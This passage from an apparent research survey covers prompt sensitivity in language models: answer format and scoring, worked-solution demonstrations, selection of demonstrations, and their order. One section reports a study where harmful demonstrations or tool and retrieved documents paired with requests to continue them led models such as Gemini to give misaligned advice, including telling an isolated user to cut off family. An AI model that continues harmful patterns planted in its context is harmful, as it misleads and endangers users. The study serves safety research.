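where $P_f$ is the share of answers the software can read and $C_f$ is the share of those that are correct. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with either of two formats, but the software can read all of its answers in one format and only half in the other. Its measured accuracy is then 80% with the first and 40% with the second.

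Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured accuracy separately from the share of answers that software could read. He collected 140,000 answers from four open models, using questions from seven collections and five answer formats. The average gap between the best and worst format was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76.3 points for Phi-4. When the format required JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with code-block markers, which the instructions did not allow. The software could read only 2.8% of Phi-4's JSON answers, and the model's accuracy in that format was 0.7%. Across all the tests, accuracy rose by about 8 points for every 10-point rise in the share of answers the software could read, after allowing for differences between models, tasks and formats.

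Mehta limited each answer to 24 tokens, which probably made some formats look worse than they are, because one of them asked for reasoning before the answer. His prompts also had no demonstrations, which might have shown Phi-4 how to format its answers. An unreadable answer is a real failure if another program has to read the JSON, but it is weak evidence that the model didn't know the answer.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods account for much of the sensitivity to prompts reported in earlier studies. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six sets of questions, using 12 prompts that differed in the wording of the instruction and the form of the answer. They first scored the open models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the options. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions,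 Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to about half a point.

One possible reason is that a model trained to chat may tend to begin its reply with "The answer is". The probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token would then be a poor guide to the answer it would eventually give. The problem is rigid scoring, not scoring by software in general. On a set of mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's.

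This explains a lot, but probably not everything. Hua and colleagues did not vary the separators between demonstrations, so their results don't directly test those of Su and colleagues. Su and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and scored its written answers rather than its probabilities. GPT-4o got 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the demonstrations and 33.0% with a question mark. Some of that 46-point gap may come from how the answers were extracted. After their first extraction program failed, Su and colleagues used one that looked for a letter at the start of the reply or after words such as "answer is", and it may have missed answers written in other ways. With 28 of the 30 separators, GPT-4o scored between 61% and 79%.

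Individual answers can also change while the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B 50 questions from each of several collections, using 12 prompts for each question, and had people check the answers. The model was right with some prompts and wrong with others on 14% of the questions from ARC-Challenge and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions.

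Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found a similar pattern in four models. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every question. On average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between phrasing and question, meaning that a phrasing that helped with one question hurt with another. Averaging the results largely cancels out these effects.

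Sadrieh also found that the phrasing of training examples matters. Developers often fine-tune a model on several phrasings of the same instruction to make it less sensitive to wording. For 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two phrasings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of their total size. Sadrieh tested two ways of resolving these conflicts before each update, and they nearly halved the variability across phrasings in models where all the weights were trained, with little loss of accuracy.

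None of these tests covers the strongest models of 2026. Even among older models, results differ so much that one model's figure is a poor guide to another's.

### Worked solutions as a guide to format

Many prompts for mathematics problems include worked examples, on the assumption that they teach the model how to reason. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using GSM8K (1,319 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems for high-school students). Their models were mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

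The researchers first noticed a fault in the usual scoring of GSM8K. The software took the last number in the reply as the answer, even when the model had boxed a different number. In one case the model correctly boxed 6, but the software took 12. Under this scoring, demonstrations seemed to help, largely because they led the models to end their replies in a form the software could read.

To see which part of the demonstrations raised accuracy, Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of the text with "xxx". Accuracy fell at each step. When they replaced the questions and the reasoning but kept the closing phrase "So the answer is", some of the benefit remained. When they replaced that phrase too, accuracy returned to the level without demonstrations.

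They then corrected the scoring by reading the number in the box. With this change, the stronger models usually did at least as well with no demonstrations as with eight, whichever of seven methods the researchers used to choose them. Changing the number of demonstrations helped in a few cases, but typically by only about 0.2 points. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better as demonstrations than the standard ones. Qwen2.5-72B did better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none, but such gains were rare. Three weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B, still improved significantly with demonstrations after the correction.

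Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations. As evidence, they report that replacing half the tokens in the solutions with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, especially for the 72B model. But their error counts suggest that Llama-3.1-8B, at least, did not ignore them. On GSM8K it got 183 questions wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. Adding the demonstrations therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct ones wrong. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. The demonstrations affected many answers but barely improved accuracy, though other text of the same length might have had a similar effect.

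### The same harmful answers as behaviour and as documents

Presentation can also indicate to a model what a text is for. Bad advice, for example, can appear in a prompt as an earlier assistant reply or as an excerpt from a document. Developers need to know whether this difference affects the model's behaviour, because many applications put retrieved documents, old conversations and demonstrations into the same prompt.

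Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that harmful demonstrations on a narrow subject can cause emergent misalignment without any training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context. Telling a model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger. However, prompts with such demonstrations both expose the model to harmful text and present that text as the assistant's own replies, with a space for the next one, which invites the model to continue in the same way.

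Liu and colleagues tested this with sets of eight harmful answers on one subject, either risky financial advice or extreme sports. In one version of the prompt, each answer was a demonstration, given as the assistant's reply to a user's question. In the other, the same answers appeared word for word and in the same order as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. The researchers then asked a standard set of 64 questions, many of them about unrelated matters such as wishes or philosophy.

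Claude Opus 4.8 scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A reply counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was at least 50. Incoherent replies stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

The main model was a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each subject, the researchers drew ten non-overlapping sets of harmful answers. They presented each set both as demonstrations and as documents, and collected 64 replies each way. With financial advice, 30.6% of the replies were misaligned after the demonstrations and 0.6% after the documents. With extreme sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. For example, when a user felt isolated after moving abroad, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home if the answers were presented as demonstrations. If the same answers were presented as documents,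 it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The demonstrations did more harm in all ten sets for both subjects, by 11 to 41 points for finance and 20 to 44 for sports. If the presentation made no difference, either version would be equally likely to do more harm in each set, and the chance of the same version doing more harm in all ten would be $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.2%.

Some of the 64 questions were close to the subjects of the harmful answers, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without those that touched on money, physical risk, health, crime or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, the rates were 28.6% against 1.1% for finance and 31.4% against 1.4% for sports. They also tried 35 new questions with four prompt layouts. The gap was more than 50 percentage points in every case, partly because the new questions were designed to bring out bad traits.

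The scores rest on human ratings as well as Claude's judgement. Two people independently rated 320 replies without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them, and a third person settled their six disagreements.

| Harmful answers presented as | People's rating (% misaligned) | Claude's rating (% misaligned) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance demonstrations | 31.3 | 27.5 |
| Finance documents | 0.0 | 0.0 |
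| Sports demonstrations | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Sports documents | 1.3 | 0.0 |

In a second check, one person rated 80 replies from the later experiments. This rater agreed with Claude on all 14 replies that Claude had judged misaligned, and found 20 that Claude had missed. All 20 came from prompts that asked the model to continue the harmful pattern or follow an attack, so the misalignment rates for those prompts are probably too low.

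### Exposure and invitation

The documents did less damage than the demonstrations, which suggests that exposure to harmful text isn't enough to explain the effect. But layout could also explain the difference, because only the demonstrations have questions and answers. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of financial answers to Gemini in eight ways.

| Presentation of the same answers | Misaligned replies (%) |
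| --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers, described as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Record of the assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| Record of the assistant's replies, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue the pattern | 68.0 |

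The layout of questions and answers had almost no effect when the prompt described them as bad examples or as other people's cases. Documents became more harmful than demonstrations when the model was asked to continue the documents' pattern.

The effect needs both harmful content and some invitation to continue it. The researchers wrote safe versions of the harmful answers, matched in length to within two words, and tested both versions on the 35 unrelated questions, with and without a request to continue. With the request, harmful answers led to misaligned replies 54.3% of the time for both finance and sports. Without it, the rate was 0% for finance and 1.4% for sports. Safe answers led to no misaligned replies in either case. Demonstrations imply the invitation through their form.

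One possible Bayesian interpretation is that demonstrations are evidence about how the assistant behaves, while documents are mainly evidence about what somebody else wrote. But Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction following would explain the results with explicit requests just as well. A model that follows instructions will give harmful replies when asked to continue harmful ones.

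The apparent source of the text matters too, but only for some models. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's earlier turns or in the output of a tool, an outside program the model can call. They ended only some of the prompts with a request to continue. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies.

| Model and subject | Assistant, no request | Assistant, request | Tool, no request | Tool, request |
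| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Gemini continued the pattern whichever source it came from, while Grok almost never continued it when it came from a tool. The difference for Grok is large, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

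A more realistic test used a search system that retrieved eight documents for each question from an equal mix of harmful and safe ones. On questions about the documents' subject, Gemini gave unsafe answers 1.0% of the time for finance and 2.6% for sports when the prompt presented the documents as evidence. These rates rose to 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt included a request to follow the behaviour in the documents. When the prompt included that request, 4.5% of Gemini's coherent replies to broader questions were misaligned for finance, compared with none without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. For sports, the share with the request was 50%, but only 22 replies were scored.

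### Models with little or no gap

Gemini was the most susceptible model in the study. For finance, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's replies were misaligned after demonstrations and none were after documents. Kimi K2.5 showed almost no difference between the two formats for finance, but 6.2% of its replies were misaligned after demonstrations that stated false beliefs, compared with none after documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies with either format.

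The evidence for those last three models is limited, because Liu and colleagues tested them only in a small trial with 32 replies for each version and subject. A model with a true rate of 6.2%, like Kimi's, would give no misaligned replies out of 32 about one time in eight. In larger tests of open models, Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights, Qwen3-32B and two Mistral models showed no consistent gap, some of them with as many as 128 demonstrations. Most refused or became incoherent instead of copying the reckless advice.

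About 40% of Gemini's replies were misaligned when the prompt contained two, four or eight financial demonstrations, but only 8% were misaligned with 64, as the model refused more often. The belief dynamics formula predicts the opposite, since each further demonstration should add evidence for the bad behaviour. But Liu and colleagues used only one collection of answers for this test, so the decline may come from the particular answers they added or from the length of the prompt.

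## Should demonstrations resemble the question or cover a range of cases?

Developers may have thousands of labelled examples but room for only eight in the prompt, and they can pick a different eight for every question. The usual rule is to pick the examples most similar to the question. This often works well, but examples that resemble the question also tend to resemble each other, so all eight may give the model the same information.

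### Selection by similarity

The rule became standard after Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, showed how much it could help. They had noticed that GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews varied from 86.9% to 95.8% in five trials with different random demonstrations. Their method starts with an encoder, a smaller language model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The encoder computes an embedding $e_i$ for the input of every example in the pool, and an embedding $q$ for the question. A program then compares them, usually by cosine similarity:

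$$\cos(q, e_i) = \frac{q \cdot e_i}{\|q\| \, \|e_i\|}$$

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program takes the $k$ examples with the highest values and puts them in the prompt with their answers.

On Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 28.6% correctly with 64 random demonstrations and 41.6% with the 64 most similar to the question. When it described tables in words, using similar demonstrations instead of random ones raised its score for overlap with a reference text from 28.4 to 40.3, with only two demonstrations. Choosing demonstrations from a larger pool also helped, because the pool was more likely to contain something close to the question.

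Whether the nearest examples helped also depended on the encoder used to find them. On TriviaQA, random examples scored 59.2%. The nearest examples scored 57.5% with a general-purpose encoder and 62.4% with one trained to compare sentence meanings.

Some of the gain came from examples that almost contained the answer. One test question asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan are modelled on, and the search found nearly the same question with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". But GPT-3 did more than copy such answers. With the general-purpose encoder, it scored 40.0% on Natural Questions, compared with 24.0% for repeating the nearest example's answer. The examples could also clarify what a question meant. GPT-3 named the Library of Congress when asked where the Dewey decimal system came from after random demonstrations. It correctly named Melvil Dewey after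 similar ones, such as a question about where the formula for the area of a circle came from (Archimedes).

### When the nearest examples repeat each other

Suppose rice costs £4 per kilogram and the question is how much 500 grams cost after a 20% discount. The model needs to apply a discount and convert units. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each embedding have two numbers, one for discounts and one for units. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

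| Example in the pool | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a coat after a 30% discount | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Price of a lamp after a 15% discount | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Price of some shoes after a 40% discount | (1, 0) | 0.8 |
| Number of grams in 2.5 kilograms | (0, 1) | 0.6 |

The three nearest examples all cover discounts, and none covers units. The rule compares each example with the question separately, so it doesn't detect that the coat example makes the lamp and shoe examples redundant. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can reveal this duplication, but computing them requires running the model many times.

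A cheaper solution is to score the whole set $S$ by how well it covers what the question needs:

$$f(S) = \sum_t n_t \, \max_{j \in S} c_{jt}$$

Here $n_t$ is how much the question requires skill $t$, and $c_{jt}$ is how much example $j$ teaches it. The coat example alone scores 0.8. Adding the lamp example leaves the score at 0.8, while adding the grams example raises it to 1.4. A prompt with the coat and grams examples therefore covers both skills, whatever the third example is.

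This score has diminishing returns, because an example adds less to a set that already covers its subject. The technical term is submodular. For any set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and any example $x$ outside both,

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \; \geq \; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

The lamp example would add 0.8 to the score of an empty prompt, but it adds nothing once the coat example is included. Submodularity is useful because it makes a simple greedy search reliable. The search starts with an empty set and keeps adding the example that raises the score most. If adding an example never lowers the score, the search is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. The guarantee applies only to the score, which may not predict the model's accuracy.

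Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Biomedical In-Context Learning*, used such a search to choose 100 examples from a large medical collection, and then picked three of the 100 as demonstrations. Their score has two parts:

$$f(S) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in S} w_{ij} + \lambda \log \det W_S$$

The first part adds up the cosine similarity $w_{ij}$ between each text $i$ in the collection $V$ and the chosen example $j$ closest to it. The second part penalises similarity between the chosen examples. For two examples with similarity $w$, the determinant is $1 - w^2$, so its logarithm is zero when $w = 0$ and falls without limit as $w$ approaches 1. The weight $\lambda$ has to be small, or adding an example could lower the total.

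One task was to identify how two drugs interact, though most of the test sentences mentioned no interaction. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the method scored 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a method that drew 100 candidates at random and took the most similar. This score is an average across categories that counts rare ones as much as common ones. Overall accuracy fell from 78% to 75%, so the method did better on rare categories but worse on common ones. The researchers fine-tuned the models on each task first, so the results may not hold for prompting alone.

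### Covering the topics a question needs

In September 2025, Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, proposed a method that also considers what the model already knows. A small network estimates how much the question needs each topic $t$ and how much each example covers it. The researchers also measure the model's accuracy on each topic without demonstrations, $m_t$. An example's relevance is

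$$r = \sum_t \frac{n_t \, c_t}{m_t}$$

After each choice, the method counts only the coverage that a further example would add. Suppose that the model in the rice example gets 80% of discount problems right but only 40% of unit conversions. The coat then scores 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the grams score 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the method picks the grams first, even though they are less similar to the question. (The full method also gives some weight to ordinary similarity.)

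In one case, Llama-3.2-1B was asked what to call organisms that mainly eat plants. The first demonstration was about carnivores. An earlier method, which picks the examples that most reduce the model's uncertainty, added a second one about carnivores. The topic method instead added one about herbivores and then one about omnivores. With the topic method, the perplexity of the correct answer (1 would mean the model was certain of it) fell from 2.87 with no demonstrations to 2.15 after the first, 1.63 after the second and 1.37 after the third. But the demonstration about herbivores states that they eat plants, so it practically contains the answer.

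The table shows accuracy in percent on medical multiple-choice questions with five demonstrations.

| Model | Random | Nearest | Topic coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 71.0 | 74.3 | 78.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.5 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 70.3 | 72.4 |

Similarity alone accounts for most of the improvement in two of the three models. Kweon and colleagues also used Llama-3.2-1B to test whether avoiding redundancy matters. When they scored each example without regard to the ones already chosen, accuracy on the medical questions fell by a small but real amount, from 41.8% to 40.1%.

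### When each policy works best

*The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang, 2025) compares four policies for choosing examples, using the same tasks for each. One picks examples at random, and another picks those nearest to the question. The "diverse" policy first reduces the pool to 100 examples that differ from each other, then takes the nearest of those. The "mixed" policy starts with the nearest example, then picks each further one by giving equal weight to its similarity to the question and its difference from the examples already chosen. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B with four demonstrations.

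| Task | Random | Nearest | Diverse | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 91.3 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 92.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 71.2 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| School mathematics | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| Writing database queries | 12.5 | 62.8 | 33.8 | 71.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.0 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 73.3 |

The choice of demonstrations matters a great deal only for database queries, where the model has to learn an unfamiliar set of query patterns from them. Random examples rarely show the right patterns, and the four nearest examples may all show the same one. For reading comprehension, the model mostly needs to see what form an answer takes, which any example can show. Going from one nearest example to four raised accuracy from 37% to 63% on queries but only from 67% to 74% on reading comprehension.

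Xiao and colleagues conclude that diversity helps more on harder tasks. The results on the query task support this, and within that task the mixed policy beat the nearest examples by about 11 points on hard questions and 4 on easy ones. The mathematics results hardly support it, since all four policies scored within about half a point of each other, and with Mistral-7B the nearest examples did slightly better than random ones.

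Choosing similar examples also stops helping when the pool doesn't match the questions. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B scored 42.4% with the nearest examples and 38.0% with random ones when the pool came from the same set. With a pool of school problems, it scored 41.0% with the nearest examples and 42.1% with random ones. One likely reason is that the nearest example in a poorly matched pool shares the question's wording but not its method.

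Most tasks need only a little diversity. Kapuriya, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, took three times as many similar examples as they needed and removed the most repetitive ones. This did better than choosing by similarity alone in 15 of 24 tests, equally well in two and worse in seven, but only six of the improvements were statistically significant. The gains mostly came with settings that still gave similarity at least half the weight, and with seven or more demonstrations; a prompt with only three has little room for variety.

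### Dissimilar examples that correct mistakes

Similarity is harder to define for questions about pictures, because similar pictures can come with unrelated questions. Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Provoking Multi-modal Few-Shot LVLM via Exploration-Exploitation In-Context Learning*, trained a separate network to choose two demonstrations for each question. They ran the vision-language model with several pairs the network had chosen, then made the network more likely to choose the pairs that led to correct answers.

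On OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge about a picture, Qwen-VL scored 57.5 with no demonstrations, 60.6 with similar ones, 61.1 with random ones and 64.7 with the trained network's choices. Where the network's choices corrected an answer, they were less similar to the question than the demonstrations that had led to the wrong answer. For one question about a small object in the background of a living room, selecting by similarity retrieved other pictures of people playing games indoors, which drew the model's attention to the main subject of the picture. The network instead chose demonstrations that asked about small background objects.

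These examples were useful because they matched what the question asked, and their difference in appearance was probably incidental. Random examples are dissimilar too, and they scored only half a point more than similar ones. The analysis also leaves out questions the model answered correctly with similar examples but incorrectly with the network's choices. On another benchmark, similar examples scored slightly higher than the network's choices for judging a picture as a whole (57.2 against 56.8). For mathematics questions about pictures, no demonstrations worked best.

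### Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations

Agarwal et al. (2024) and Bertsch et al. (2024) studied prompts with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations and found that careful selection helps less as the number grows. A plausible reason is that the two-hundredth nearest example may not be very similar to the question, and a large random set will probably include some close matches anyway.

The broadest later test is *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), which covers 18 datasets and three models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. With 64 demonstrations, choosing by similarity was significantly better than random choice in only 5 of 54 comparisons, and choosing for diversity was significantly better in 7. Similarity did help when the prompt held only a few examples. In almost all cases, the embeddings of 64 chosen examples enclosed over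 80% of the space enclosed by the full dataset, so a selection method had little left to cover. However, the researchers repeated the translation and summarisation tests only three times each, which makes modest gains hard to detect. Nine of the 12 significant results came from classification, where they repeated each test ten times.

In *Refract ICL*, Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared random examples with ones that shared words with the question, giving rare words more weight. Scores run from 0 to 1.

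| Task | Random, 1 example | Word match, 1 example | Random, 100 examples | Word match, 100 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-label classification | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Labelling words in a sentence | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| English to Japanese translation | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

The advantage of selection nearly disappears in the first task and shrinks in the second, but does not shrink in translation. The translated texts were technical documentation, where the same phrases probably recur, so a search can find a close match that random choice would miss. On two other datasets for which Akula and colleagues show results, selection still beat random choice with as many as 2,000 demonstrations. Whether selection is worth the effort therefore depends on how much a specific example can help the model with a specific question. These models all date from 2024,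 and stronger ones may depend less on close matches.

More examples are not always better, however they are chosen. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* reports that performance improves steadily as the number of random demonstrations rises from 4 to 128, but mainly on open-ended tasks, whose long answers contain more to learn from. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B went from the best of the tested models with 4 demonstrations to the worst with 128.

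### Combining similar and fixed examples

Choosing demonstrations at random also saves computation in long prompts, because every question can use the same set. The software can process that set once and store the results. Choosing new demonstrations for each question means processing the whole prompt again, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a compromise in which most demonstrations stay fixed and the rest are chosen for their similarity to each question. In a prompt with 200 demonstrations, for example, 180 stay fixed and 20 change. Suppose that each demonstration and the question have 100 tokens. Choosing all 200 by similarity requires about $20{,}100^2$, or 404 million, comparisons between tokens. If the computation for the fixed part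 is stored and reused, only 2,100 tokens are new, and the model makes about $18{,}000 \times 2{,}100 + 2{,}100^2$, or 42 million, comparisons. That is roughly a tenth as many, but still about 20 times as many as a completely fixed prompt requires.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the compromise consistently did better than random choice and matched or beat the strongest alternative. In a task of sorting questions into 50 categories, adding similar examples beyond the first 50 made almost no difference to accuracy. Adding random examples was still raising accuracy at 200, but it remained lower than with similar examples. A second version of the compromise replaces the random examples with ones close to the centres of clusters of test questions, so that the fixed part covers the kinds of question the model will face.

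### Searching over whole sets

All of these methods guess which examples will be useful from their embeddings or topics. Testing the model with every possible set would be more direct, but a pool of only 100 examples contains more than 75 million sets of five. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing many machines with unknown payouts wants to find the best ones without wasting money on the rest. Here each set of demonstrations is a machine, and playing it means measuring the model's accuracy on some validation questions with that set in the prompt.

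The method estimates the accuracy of a set $S$ as

$$\hat{\rho}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the average similarity of example $i$ to the validation questions and $\alpha_i$ is a coefficient learned from the results so far. Testing one set therefore also improves the estimates for every other set that shares an example with it. The algorithm keeps a group of leading sets and a shortlist of challengers, which it refreshes with random new sets. In each round it finds the leader and challenger whose ranking is least certain and tests the set that should do most to settle it. It stops when no challenger is likely to overtake a leader by more than a small margin. For each new question, a simple rule such as similarity then chooses among the leading sets.

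This took up to 87% fewer calls to the model than earlier search methods, without lowering accuracy. But the formula adds up separate contributions, so it can't account for redundancy between two examples that are each useful alone, like the coat and the lamp. It also ignores the order of the demonstrations.

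## How much does the order of demonstrations matter?

Eight demonstrations can be arranged in 40,320 orders. For a task such as judging film reviews, the order carries no information and should not affect the answers, but with early language models it did. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, tested every order of four film-review demonstrations on the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. With one set of four, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Even with only two demonstrations, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 51.3% when the positive review came before the negative one instead of after it.

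Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found similar swings in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion weights. Some of the 24 orders of four film reviews gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. An order that was good for one model was often bad for another. For example, one order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. When the researchers ranked the 24 orders by accuracy, the rankings for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

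### Biases towards certain labels

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Zhao and colleagues trace this to three biases. The model favours labels that are frequent in the prompt (majority label bias) and labels near the prompt's end (recency bias). It also favours words that are frequent in the pretraining text (common token bias). For example, GPT-3 chose the label "book" 11 times as often as "artist" in a dataset where both were equally common.

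Of these biases, only recency bias depends on the order, and it can be stronger than majority label bias. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, GPT-3 2.7B called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The bias also affected questions without a fixed set of answers. In prompts with four factual questions and their answers, the model repeated the fourth answer 16.1 percentage points more often than it should have, and the first answer 8.5 points more often.

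This fits the finding that attention heads tend to give later demonstrations more weight. The model also represents each demonstration using information only from the ones before it, so reordering the demonstrations changes their representations. But recency bias doesn't always occur. Qiu and colleagues found that misleading reviews did the most damage to Llama-3.1-8B when they came first.

### Measuring the bias and dividing it out

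Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. Suppose a prompt contains "Subpar acting", labelled "negative", and then "Beautiful film", labelled "positive". The first step is to replace the question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but GPT-3 gave "positive" 61.8% and "negative" 38.2%. The second step is to divide the probability of each label $y$ on a real question by its probability on the empty input:

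$$s_y = \frac{p_y}{p_y^{empty}}$$

If a real review gets 55% for "positive" and 45% for "negative", the calibrated scores are 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, so the answer changes from "positive" to "negative". With two labels, calibration raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

With four demonstrations, calibration raised GPT-3 2.7B's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 was already accurate and improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%. *Calibrate Before Use* averages the bias over three empty inputs. Each input raised accuracy on its own, but the average worked best on a set of news articles. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later version that uses random words from the task's own texts.

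Calibration doesn't remove the effect of order. Lu and colleagues found that it raised GPT-2's accuracy a lot, but that accuracy still varied widely between orders. One likely reason is that calibration shifts the log-odds for every question by the same amount. This can correct a model that answers "positive" too often, but if a bad order makes the model score some negative reviews as more positive than some positive ones, no single threshold can separate the two groups.

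### Changing the order and changing the demonstrations

Most later research focused on choosing demonstrations, assuming that the choice matters more than the order. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, November 2025) tested this assumption on 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, and on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, answering exam questions and solving mathematics problems. For each task, the researchers drew ten sets of demonstrations, put each set in ten orders, and measured accuracy on 500 questions. The prompts had 8 to 28 demonstrations, with two for each label in the classification tasks.

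To apply the same order to different sets, they first sorted each set by label and then alphabetically, or only alphabetically if there were no labels. They then shuffled every set in the same ten ways. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ in order $j$, the two measures are

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,10})$$

$$\text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{std}(a_{1,j}, \ldots, a_{10,j})$$

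The ratio $r$ is selection sensitivity divided by order sensitivity, so it is above 1 if changing the demonstrations matters more than changing their order. Here is a made-up example with three sets of demonstrations and three orders.

| Accuracy (%) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Set B | 73 | 75 | 77 |
| Set C | 76 | 78 | 80 |

Each row has a standard deviation of 2, so order sensitivity is 2 points. Each column has a standard deviation of 3, so selection sensitivity is 3 points and $r$ is 1.5.

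Over all the models and tasks, selection sensitivity averaged 2.25 percentage points and order sensitivity 1.97, so changing the demonstrations mattered only about 14% more than reordering them. The average ratio of selection to order sensitivity was 1.09 for classification and 1.46 for tasks where the model writes out an answer. A worked solution contains more information than a label, which may be why its content matters more.

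GPT-5-nano had the lowest ratio of selection sensitivity to order sensitivity, 0.85 (0.0198 to 0.0234). Three of the open models were more sensitive to order, so Li and colleagues' description of GPT-5-nano as the most order-sensitive model is true only relative to its selection sensitivity. Its order sensitivity also depended heavily on the task. It was 6.1 points when the model sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories and 1.0 on school mathematics.

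A ratio near 1 is easy to misread. Suppose the accuracies were these instead:

| Accuracy (%) | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| Set B | 72 | 74 | 70 |
| Set C | 74 | 70 | 72 |

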